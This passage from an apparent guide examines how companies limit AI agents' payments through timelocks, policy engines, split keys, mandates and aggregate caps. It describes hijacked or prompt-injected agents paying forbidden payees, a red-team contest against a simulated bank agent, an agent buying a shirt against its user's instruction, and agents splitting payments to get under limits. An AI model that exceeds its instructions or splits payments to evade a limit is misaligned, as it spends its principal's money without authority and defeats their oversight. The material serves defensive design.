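A delay on payments is useless if somebody can change the rules without waiting. An attacker who can edit the worked scheme could raise the $100 limit to $10,000 and have the agent pay $9,000 a second later. The attacker could also cut the delay to zero, or add their own address to a list of payees whose payments don't wait.

Compound's Timelock accepts a new delay only from itself, so the administrator has to queue the change like any other instruction and wait out the old delay. The new delay can never be shorter than two days. OpenZeppelin's TimelockController also makes changes to the delay wait. It can start with an admin who assigns roles without waiting, which is convenient during set-up, but OpenZeppelin advises the admin to give up that role afterwards.

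The Delay module is less strict. Its owner can change the cooldown immediately, and the new cooldown also applies to payments already in the queue. An attacker who controlled the owner's key could therefore queue a payment, set the cooldown to zero and execute it. The owner should be an account that needs several people's signatures, or one with its own timelock.

Removing a delay can be dangerous even after somebody has cancelled a bad payment. Cancelling a payment in Optimism's delay add-on doesn't invalidate the signatures on it, so the payment may become valid again if the signers later remove the add-on. Optimism advises them to advance the account's serial number past that of any cancelled payment, which invalidates the old signatures.

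Any change that removes the need for a co-signer should itself require a co-signer, not just a delay. In the worked scheme, payments above $1,000 need a co-signer. If a proposal to raise that threshold to $50,000 took effect after an hour without objections, the agent could make the proposal at night, when nobody might see it in time, and then make payments of up to $50,000 without a co-signer.

Changes that make the rules stricter can usually take effect at once, since the company may need to lower a limit or remove a payee quickly. Lengthening the delay is an exception. OpenZeppelin found that an administrator of Compound's Timelock could freeze the contract by setting a very long delay by mistake, because the correction would also have to wait. Compound added a 30-day maximum in response.

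## The case for software as the second signer

A policy engine works at any hour and applies the same rules to every request, whereas a human co-signer may be asleep when a request arrives, and a delay can run out before anyone reads the notice. Supporters would give the engine the second signature on most payments and leave people the few that its rules can't settle. It also hardly slows the agent down. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for one such engine.

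### Eight checks in a fixed order

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that spend other people's money and describes its policy engine step by step. The principal signs a policy, and the engine compares each payment request with it. The engine runs the checks in a fixed order, and a request fails the policy as soon as it fails one of them. The settings below come from a sample policy that uses dollars and that Wang plans to use in tests.

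| Check | Sample setting |
|---|---|
| 1. Size of the payment | At most $100 |
| 2. Time of day | 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. |
| 3. Payee | One of 10 listed addresses |
| 4. Blockchain | One of 3 |
| 5. Type of transaction | One of 4 |
| 6. First payment | A person must review it |
| 7. Balance left afterwards | At least $10 |
| 8. Running totals | At most $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month |

The $60 purchase of market data at ten in the morning would pass all eight checks if the seller is on the list and the agent has paid under this policy before. The $600 repair would fail the first check, so the engine would send a request to the principal's phone. If nobody answered, the request would lapse after the default 30 minutes. For a repair ordered at 2:05 a.m., the request would lapse at 2:35, whereas under the one-hour delay the money would leave at 3:05.

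Two of the checks cover less than their names suggest. The sixth applies only to the agent's first payment under the policy, so a later payment to a new supplier doesn't trigger it. The eighth keeps separate totals for each asset, and Wang counts the same stablecoin on two blockchains as two assets. An agent with a $500 daily limit for USDC on each of three blockchains could spend $1,500 a day.

The engine must also handle simultaneous requests. Suppose $80 of the day's budget remains and the agent submits two $60 payments at the same instant. If the engine checked both before recording either, both would pass. Wang's engine checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so only $20 remains when it checks the second request.

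Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. The paper describes how to test this but reports no results yet.

### The loosest policy decides

An agent can have several policies, and Wang's engine approves a payment if any of them permits it. Each policy is a separate permission, such as "up to $100 to this supplier", so the company can add a supplier without rewriting the other policies. The drawback is that adding a strict policy doesn't block payments that a looser one permits.

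Suppose the company adds a policy for emergencies, such as a pipe bursting at night, that allows payments of up to $5,000 to any payee at any hour without review. At 3 a.m. a hijacked agent requests $4,900 for an address nobody at the company has seen before. The request fails the everyday policy's first check. The engine then moves on to the emergency policy, which permits the payment, and signs despite the everyday limit, opening hours and payee list.

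Wang acknowledges that the most permissive matching policy determines the outcome, and makes the principal responsible for not issuing broad ones. To make policies harder to loosen, the protocol requires the principal's fingerprint or face scan to raise a spending limit or clear the payee list, and an ordinary confirmation to add a payee. These safeguards stop the agent from writing itself an emergency policy, but not from using one that the principal approved last year and forgot.

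*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building rules into agents, combines rules the opposite way, letting any one hard rule block an action. Uchibeke's engine likewise refuses a payment as soon as one rule forbids it. The everyday $100 limit would then stop the emergency payment too, so the company would have to write an explicit exception or wake someone up. This is less convenient when a pipe bursts, but it is the safer default for money that nobody can recover. A company that prefers Wang's approach needs at least one overall cap that no policy can override, such as a low balance in the agent's account.

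### Giving the engine a key

An engine's refusal stops a payment only if the agent can't pay without the engine's approval. Wang warns that the protocol's guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing function directly. One solution is to make the account require two keys and give one to the engine. The agent signs a payment and sends it to the engine, which adds the second signature only if its checks pass.

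A single key can give the same result if software splits it into two shares. The agent and the engine each compute part of a signature from their own share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the whole key. Alqithami's survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a policy service that joins the signing only when a payment meets its rules, which gives the service a veto.

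A third key makes the account easier to recover. In a 2-of-3 account, any two of the agent, the engine and the treasurer can sign a payment. The agent and the engine sign everyday payments. The agent and the treasurer can sign a payment that the engine rejects, or keep paying suppliers while the engine's server is down. The treasurer and the engine can replace a hijacked agent's key if the engine's rules allow it to sign that change.

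An attacker who controls both the agent and the engine can take everything, so the engine should run on a different machine, under different administrators. Alqithami treats a compromise of the agent, policy engine and signer together as the worst failure of such a system.

The engine also has to read what it signs, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment as $60 and submit a transaction for $6,000. Wang's engine takes the payee and the amount from the transaction itself. It doesn't sign a bare hash, which shows neither, and any transaction it can't read goes to a person.

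Some wallets give the engine the only key that can move money. MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, describes such a design for developers. The agent's key only proves that a request came from the agent. The signing key stays in an enclave, a sealed part of a server, and only the enclave can apply the policy and sign. This is simpler than requiring two keys to sign, but an attacker who breaks into the enclave can move the money without the agent.

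MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a wallet for agents with two modes. Guard Mode applies a rolling 24-hour limit and several allowlists, and any payment outside them waits for the owner's approval by phone or email. Beast Mode drops the limit and the lists but still scans for malicious transactions. The owner switches modes by running the set-up command again, so a company should make sure its agent can't run that command.

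Cronian and Johnson's *ERC-8196* (2026), a standard for Ethereum, lets an agent's wallet carry out a transaction only if the transaction comes with cryptographic proof that it complies with the owner's policy.

### A budget for each session

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a simpler engine for small purchases. *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the full release of this service, which lets agents pay for data and software and enforces limits in Amazon's infrastructure instead of in the agent.

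The service groups payments into sessions. Each session has an expiry time and can have a maximum total, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*. In one example, an agent can spend up to $100 within 60 minutes. Once the agent reaches either limit, the service denies further payments, and somebody has to open a new session before the agent can continue.

Like Safe's spending allowance, a session budget doesn't limit single payments. That matters less for the purchases the service mainly handles, which often cost less than a dollar, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. The budget also resets with each session. A company that opens a $100 session for each of an agent's 30 daily tasks has allowed it to spend $3,000 a day, so the company still needs a separate daily cap.

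Whether the limit holds then depends on who can open a session. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* describes a form of dual control for software, in which one role creates sessions and sets their budgets, another makes payments, and neither can do both. AWS warns developers not to combine the two powers, because the caller could then get round its limit by opening new sessions with bigger budgets.

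### Fourteen models with and without a check

The largest test of a rule check on payments comes from a public contest. Between March and August 2026, people competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money to payees it wasn't allowed to pay. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 models from eight developers under two conditions. Every transfer the model requested went through in the first condition, while in the second a rule check first compared each request with the agent's permissions. The models, instructions and attempts were the same in both conditions.

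The main comparison covers three configurations in which the agent was allowed to pay some payees but not others. Without the check, the models sent money to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs.

The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions behind these runs, and one session produced 67 of the failures. Runs that replay the same session aren't independent, so Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty from the number of sessions, not runs. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 0.38% for 790 sessions.

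A working check should produce this zero. A program that compares a payee with a list will refuse every payee missing from the list, unless it has a bug or the agent can get round it. The benchmark found neither problem. The agent also made at least one permitted payment in 25,370 of the runs behind the zero, so the check wasn't simply blocking everything.

In another configuration, the agent was instructed to try to make payments but had no permission to pay anyone. The models often asked again after a refusal. Here too the check refused all 9,385 requests, whereas a person might have given in or stopped reading them.

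The benchmark provides much less evidence about spending limits. In the three main configurations, the check refused 187 requests, of which 148 named a forbidden payee and only 13 broke a limit. Uchibeke did not test whether an agent could split a payment to stay under a limit. Nobody judged whether the permitted payments were wise, so a payment to a listed payee counted as permitted even if an attacker had talked the model into it. Every request came from an attack, so the results don't show how often the check would refuse legitimate requests.

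Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark alone. The main result comes from the record of executed payments, not anyone's opinion, and Uchibeke has released the data and scoring code so others can recompute it.

### Five places to put the check

A check can run before a payment, after it, or on the text that the agent writes. Besanson compared five arrangements in a simulated purchasing department, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. Under the department's three rules, orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and spending was supposed to slow once the total for the past 24 hours reached €475,000. The simulation rewarded the agent for total spending, which gave it a reason to break all three rules.

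| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Breaches of the 24-hour threshold | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after payment | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow with a test for large orders | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Policy engine before payment | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
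| SARC, with checks before and after payment | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

The figures are averages per 1,000 orders. An audit after payment recorded the large orders but stopped none of them. The text filter did little better, because an agent places an order by calling a tool, and the filter can't reliably detect those calls. All three arrangements that checked the amount before payment stopped every large order.

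The other columns depend mostly on which rules each arrangement had. The fixed workflow had no rule for new suppliers, so nearly all of them got through. SARC reduced breaches of the 24-hour threshold by 89.5% compared with the policy engine, but only SARC had a rule that slowed spending after the total crossed the threshold. Besanson says a policy engine with the same rule would probably do about as well. The simulation therefore supports checking before payment, but it doesn't show that SARC is better than an ordinary policy engine with a full set of rules.

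The last column shows that SARC still sent about one order in six to a person, so the software did not fully replace the co-signer. Besanson assumes six minutes per case, which comes to 16 hours of work for every 1,000 orders. Most of that work came from the rule on new suppliers, so a company could save much of the time by approving its regular suppliers in advance.

### Fixed rules and AI reviewers

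A policy engine compares values, so it always gives the same answer for the same payment, balance and running totals, and an auditor can work out that answer in advance. An AI reviewer, a language model that reads each request before payment, can try to judge whether the payment is necessary, which a policy engine can't do. For example, it could compare the invoice with the work order, or flag the purchase of a second copy of the same market data.

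Such judgements need different controls. Gong suggests confidence bands, thresholds for unusual behaviour and signed logs. A reviewer using confidence bands, for example, might approve a payment that is almost certainly legitimate, refuse an obvious fraud and send anything in between to the office manager.

An AI reviewer is less predictable than a rule. It can answer the same question differently on different days, and prompt injection can influence it. Besanson warns that a check run by a language model is unpredictable in the same way as the behavior it is supposed to limit. Reliability also depends on the choice of model. In the APort benchmark, two models read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Uchibeke reports that one found 99.1% of the successes confirmed by payment records and the other found 64.4%. This was a question of fact that a simple program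 could answer by reading the payments. Judging whether a repair was necessary is harder, and no payment record can confirm the answer.

Fixed rules and an AI reviewer work best together if the rules come first. The rules engine refuses any payment outside the limits, and the AI reviews the rest. The reviewer can stop a payment or send it to a person, but it can't override a rule, so if it misses a fraud, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone. If the reviewer could raise a limit for a good reason, an attacker could get past the limit by making one up.

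### Gaps, wrong settings and shared mistakes

Rules enforce only what they state, and even a rule that sounds complete can leave a gap. A wallet sometimes signs something broader than one payment, such as a permission that another program can use later. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,130 signed objects of this general kind and ran programs against them to see which transfers each one allowed. In these runs, 1,680 of the objects broke the buyer's terms. Of those, 265, or about 16%, had passed both an address allowlist and a check of the stated terms and expiry date.

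A more thorough engine can close that gap. A checker built by You and colleagues considers every transfer a signature could allow, and it refused all 1,680 while accepting the other 450. The test's objects were artificial, and real contracts may behave in ways it left out. Payments whose purpose is in doubt would still need a person or an AI reviewer.

Settings can also be wrong. A manager who misremembers the limit might still hesitate over a $900 invoice for pens, but an engine with an extra zero in its $100 limit will approve every such invoice until somebody notices. Besanson simulated some such errors. When the check missed 10% of violations and failed to run 5% of the time, an average of 3.7 large orders per 1,000 got through without approval, compared with 26.8 when the only check was an audit afterwards. The simulated errors were random, though, and an attacker who finds an extra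 zero can exploit it every time.

Companies can reduce this risk by requiring two approvals for any change and by testing new rules on past payments before using them. The engine should also block payments when it fails. Uchibeke's specification makes this the default, although operators can turn it off.

An AI reviewer that resembles the agent may also make the same mistakes, in which case it adds little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent and the reviewer see the same invoices and each accepts 2% of the fakes. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept one fake in 2,500. If the reviewer accepts half of the fakes that fooled the agent, both will accept one in 100.

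Using a different model for the reviewer than for the agent should help. When Uchibeke replayed the contestants' full sequences of messages in the three main configurations, 73 attempts made at least one unchecked model pay a forbidden payee. Of these, 33 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five of the 14. However, the models in that test were making payments, and they might share more mistakes when reviewing payments.

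The reviewer should also use sources the agent didn't rely on. If it reads only the invoice and the agent's explanation, a forged invoice can mislead both models. A reviewer that looks up the original order in the company's own records is more likely to notice that there isn't one. The fixed payee list doesn't depend on the invoice's wording, so the engine will still refuse an unlisted payee even if both models accept the forgery.

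## The case that the amount is the wrong thing to control

Tiered schemes treat a larger payment as a riskier one. Critics object that a payment's size doesn't establish whether it is right. The company in the worked example may have agreed to the $6,000 equipment price weeks ago, while the $60 set of market data may duplicate one it already owns. The scheme would still hold the equipment payment for a co-signer and pay for the data at once.

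A limit can also miss a purchase that nobody approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If its agent accepts a cheaper quote from a different seller, the payment stays within the card's limit but exceeds the agent's purchasing authority. Under a rule based on amounts, the cheaper quote would count as safer, even if the company had chosen its supplier after a long security review.

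### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founded the company Integria AI. In her example, an agent has $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The family had authorised the spending, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. A co-signer might have caught the wrong weekend, but only if the request showed the travel dates as well as the price.

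Wagman was responding to ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 and which asks the user to approve every purchase. She expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout. Once people approve an instruction instead of each payment, the instruction has to contain more than a price. Wagman wants it to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and when the agent must ask first, such as before buying anything nonrefundable.

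She also wants agents to have a duty of loyalty to their users. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that later earned fees or advertising money from sellers would have a reason to steer purchases towards them. A spending limit wouldn't reveal this, since the steered purchase could cost the same as the one the user would have preferred.

### What the principal signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to put more of the instruction into a form that other companies can check. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

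The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details. A principal who is present signs both mandates for one finished order, while one who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions the order must meet.

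AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition sneakers. With the principal away, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They allow one pair of a particular shoe in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200. They also contain the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them.
2. A trusted screen, which runs ordinary code and no language model, shows the principal these terms. The principal confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. The sample mandates expire after an hour.
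3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the finished order at $199.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. Each contains a hash of the order, so nobody can use them to pay for a different one.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandates, open and closed, and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandates and has its payment processor take the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

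No single company has to check everything.

| Who checks | What it can confirm |
|---|---|
| The seller | The order is the one it signed, and the principal's conditions allow this seller and these items |
| The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The payee, amount, payment method and date meet the principal's conditions, and so do the number and total of any repeat payments |
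| The seller's payment processor | The payment token belongs to this order |

These checks must run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model to talk to the agent. The software must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as unmet. The seller can then send the order back for the principal to approve in person.

A mandate could solve both problems at the start of this section. If it named the supplier for the renewal, the cheaper quote from another seller would fail the check. The company could let the agent pay for the $6,000 equipment without waiting for a co-signer if the mandate named the equipment, the supplier and the agreed price.

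### What a mandate leaves out

AP2's standard conditions cover sellers, items, payees, amounts, payment methods, payment dates and repeat payments. None covers the reason for a purchase. In Wagman's example, the date condition would control when the agent pays for the flights, not when the flights leave. The family could specify the weekend only by listing the product codes of acceptable flights, which would mean doing much of the agent's work themselves.

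AP2 also has no standard condition for refundability. Developers can add one by defining its format and how to evaluate it, but every seller that doesn't support the new condition would have to treat it as unmet. Until enough sellers adopted it, the agent would often have to go back to the principal. Services are harder still, because a $600 repair has no product code. AP2 lets a seller demand confirmation when a request doesn't name a specific product, so the office manager might have to confirm the repair anyway.

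Wagman points out that meeting all of a mandate's conditions doesn't prove that the agent understood the principal's preferences or acted in their interest.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a different gap. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, without any way to know about today's instruction.

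A shop that follows AP2 should refuse this order if the agent has no mandate for it. But if the user signed an open mandate for shirts last week and it hasn't expired, the agent could use that, and the shop would see a valid mandate. AP2 therefore recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Some mandates carry the agent provider's signature instead of the user's, and the shop has to trust that the provider obtained consent. A fault in the provider's software could produce a valid mandate that nobody approved.

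Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the shop and the payment service can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or give another agent the authority to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service.

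EMVCo, which manages the standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments meant to address the same problem. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

### Granting authority by test results

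A company could also decide how much to trust an agent by testing how well it spends money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026) tested 12 models on the same 80 payment tasks. Each model had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget, use the data to answer a question and report its expenses. The payments were real USDC transfers over x402. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna passed the fewest, 36.

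Some sellers asked agents to pay again for data the agents had already bought. The agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

In one of these encounters, a seller asked both models to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001 and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Both stayed within their $0.024 budget. Any amount limit low enough to block Sonnet's mistaken payment would also have blocked Opus's purchase.

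Sonnet passed all 27 tasks in the group that tested buying data on a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that involved traps such as dishonest sellers. An agent can therefore handle a budget reliably and still be easy to cheat. The same purchase can also be worth very different amounts to the principal. In a separate set of research questions, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each spent $0.0075 on the same price data. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero.

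Chen and colleagues recommend granting spending authority according to each model's measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before payment. They work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the benchmark used to access the models and so has a commercial interest in companies using agents that buy things. The tests ran each model only once on each task, and a model with no money errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of almost 4% on similar tasks. The budgets were also small, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle a $6,000 invoice.

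Companies would also need to repeat the test whenever they changed models. Claude Fable 5.1 made payment or budget errors on 5% of the tasks, while its successor, Fable 5.2, made none.

### Keeping agents out of the account

The strictest view is that an agent should have no standing access to an account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may need permission to spend money but not money of their own. The company's treasury would keep the funds and authorise payments for particular purposes and payees. For the $600 repair, it could issue a single-use virtual card. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that the payments processor FIS has recommended giving agents cards with spending limits, lists of approved sellers and automatic expiry.

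Some large US banks refuse outside agents altogether. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Customers can still give some outside services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block agents from client accounts. Bank of America told CNBC in October 2026 that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits and thought a human should approve money leaving an account.

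The banks have a practical reason for this. An agent that logs in as the customer may be able to do anything the customer can, and a limit in the agent's own software doesn't bind the bank. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reports that such access has already happened.

The banks also have money at stake. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but deprive the banks of a cheap source of funds, so the bans are weak evidence about how dangerous agents are.

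Bank of America's position on human approval amounts to a spending limit of zero. An agent could not make a bad payment on its own, but a person would also have to approve every good one.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss when an agent stays within its budget but departs from its instructions: the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller whose agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment. No rule currently determines which of them is responsible. Bank of America says it will keep its restrictions while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in disputes, but the specification leaves the process for resolving them to others.

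Existing protections work poorly in these cases. US law, as Goodwin describes it, would presume that the family authorised the holiday bookings. The family also couldn't dispute the bookings as wrongly delivered, because they matched what the agent ordered. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney on that panel said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

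Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. In the renewal example, the agent's provider would probably pay if the company had named the supplier and the agent ignored it, but the company would probably bear the loss if it had only asked for "the cheapest renewal". A mandate would help settle which of these happened.

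Such a rule would also let insurers price the risk. Until one exists, a company whose agent pays in stablecoins should assume it will bear the loss, because it has no card issuer to ask for a refund.

### Why defenders keep the limit

Defenders of limits reply that software can check a payment's exact amount by reading the transaction itself, even if the agent has been hijacked. The software has to take the purpose largely on trust, and a hijacked agent can give a false explanation.

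AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts part of this argument. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may still choose a bad product, but the conditions in the mandate are supposed to keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". A maximum amount is one of those conditions, so a mandate can include a spending limit rather than replace it. AP2 makes the maximum optional, however, so the principal has to remember to set it.

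A limit also protects the company when the other checks fail. If an attacker asks for as much as the rules allow, the average loss per attempt is the chance that the checks miss a bad payment multiplied by the most that one payment can take. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks stop 95% of bad payments and the account holds $50,000. The average loss per attempt is $2,500 without a limit and $5 with a limit of $100 per payment. Improving the checks to 99% without adding a limit would reduce the loss only to $500. A crude limit can therefore reduce losses more than a large improvement in judging what payments are for.

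An attacker can try more than once, so the company also needs a cap on total spending. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second order unless the seller or payment company has rejected the first. But a hijacked agent might ignore that rule, and AP2 allows payment companies to refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require it. In the worked scheme, the $2,000 daily cap would still limit the loss.

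The defenders' argument is weakest for small payments, where a limit does nothing and a person's time costs more than the purchase. However, software can catch some mistakes there without judging a payment's purpose. For example, it can compare a new charge with past receipts and refuse to pay for the same filing twice. For payments above $1,000, the company could require a second signature unless the supplier, item and price matched a mandate that the treasurer had signed. The agent could then pay the $6,000 invoice alone if it matched such a mandate.

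## Can an agent avoid a limit by splitting payments?

A limit on single payments works only if the agent can't replace a large payment with several small ones. In the worked example, twelve payments of $100 would settle a $1,200 invoice without a co-signer or an hour's wait. The $2,000 aggregate cap doesn't prevent this, because the day's total is $1,200. The cap would stop the agent from doing the same with a $6,000 invoice, at least within a day.

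Splitting can therefore get a payment past its check, and the cap limits how much money can leave that way. People split payments long before software did, and governments have written rules against it.

### Rules for people who split payments

Banks in the United States must report large cash transactions to the government, and some customers try to avoid the report by splitting a deposit into smaller ones. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime if the customer intends to evade the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 on each of two consecutive days because those were the day's takings has committed no offence. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the customer is also breaking another US law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity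 worth more than $100,000 in 12 months.

A separate rule adds split payments together whatever the customer's reason. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Branches don't count separately, according to *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. FinCEN has also considered a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of one money transmitter on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither outlet knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. The rule depends on what the institution knows, so the payments count as one $14,000 transaction.

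Both rules concern cash, so an agent that splits a stablecoin payment breaks neither. But a principal faces the same choice between punishing the intent to avoid a limit and adding the payments together. Software outside the agent can add up payments exactly but cannot reliably determine why the agent made them, which is why an aggregate cap follows the FinCEN model.

In the US Army's rules for government purchase cards, *Split Purchases* prohibits cardholders from intentionally splitting a known requirement to stay under a limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. A cardholder who gets a $6,000 request on Monday and an unexpected $5,000 request on Wednesday may place two orders with the same vendor. If the cardholder knew about both on Monday and the card's limit is below $11,000, two orders would be a split. The rule also covers requirements split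 across several merchants, over time, or among several cardholders with the same supervisor. A monthly service counts at its known yearly cost, even if each bill is under the limit.

This test suits agents quite well. An investigator who suspects a human cardholder has to work out what that person knew, but with an agent, the company can keep its instructions, the invoice and a record of when the agent read it. If the agent had a $1,200 invoice before it sent the first $100 towards it, it has split a payment by the Army's definition. But the test only helps after the payments have been made, and it depends on records that the agent can't edit.

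European payment rules stop long runs of small payments in advance. Under EU authentication rules that took effect in 2019, a payment company may let a customer pay up to €30 online without the usual extra security check. The exemption runs out when payments since the last check reach a total of €100 or a count of five, whichever the company tracks. Contactless payments in shops have higher limits of €50 for one payment and €150 in total, with the same count of five. A count of five would be too low to be useful for an agent that buys data at 24 cents a time, but a much higher count could still reveal an agent stuck in a loop that has spent little.

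### Contracts that gather under a threshold

Purchase sizes can reveal that officials are gaming a threshold, which few would admit. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. The reform let public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid if the contract's expected value was below a new threshold. Above the threshold, any company could compete. The public bodies estimated the value themselves. A 2015 draft of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, describes data on more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion.

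Palguta and Pertold compared the distribution of contract values before and after the reform. Afterwards, contracts for construction and services bunched just below the new thresholds, as did contracts for goods, to a lesser degree. Among the manipulated contracts, companies with anonymous owners became three times as likely to win. Anonymous ownership can conceal a link between the winner and the official, so at least some of the officials probably wanted more than a quicker procedure.

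The study shows that people deliberately get under thresholds, but not that they do it by splitting purchases, since an official can also estimate the value too low. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined later changes to the Czech thresholds, in 2012 and 2016, and again found a concentration of contracts.

A company can run the same comparison on its agent by plotting the sizes of its payments before and after introducing a $100 limit. The earlier period matters because many prices fall just under round numbers even without a limit, such as $99 subscriptions. Palguta and Pertold's estimates of manipulation shrank when they took the earlier distribution into account. A new cluster just under $100 would give the company a reason to look at those payments together, though it wouldn't prove that the agent was splitting payments.

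### The most that splitting can take

With an aggregate cap, the number and size of the parts stop mattering. Let *A* be the most that can leave without a second signature in a window of length *W*, and let *T* be the time from the first bad payment until somebody stops the agent. If the window rolls, so that the cap covers any period of length *W*, the loss without a second signature is at most

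*A* × ⌈*T* / *W*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To see why, cut the time *T* into stretches no longer than *W*. There are ⌈*T* / *W*⌉ of them, and the cap allows at most *A* in each.

A window that resets by the calendar allows one more *A*:

*A* × (⌈*T* / *W*⌉ + 1).

The extra amount arises because *T* can begin partway through one calendar period and end partway through another. For example, the unwatched 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning are 2.6 days. This rounds up to three, so a rolling cap of $2,000 a day allows a loss of $6,000. The same hours fall on four calendar days, so a cap that resets at midnight allows a loss of $8,000. The totals are the same if stopping the agent takes a full three days.

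| Loss over three days with a cap of $2,000 a day | Rolling window | Reset at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Ten agents, each with its own cap | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Ten agents sharing one cap | $6,000 | $8,000 |

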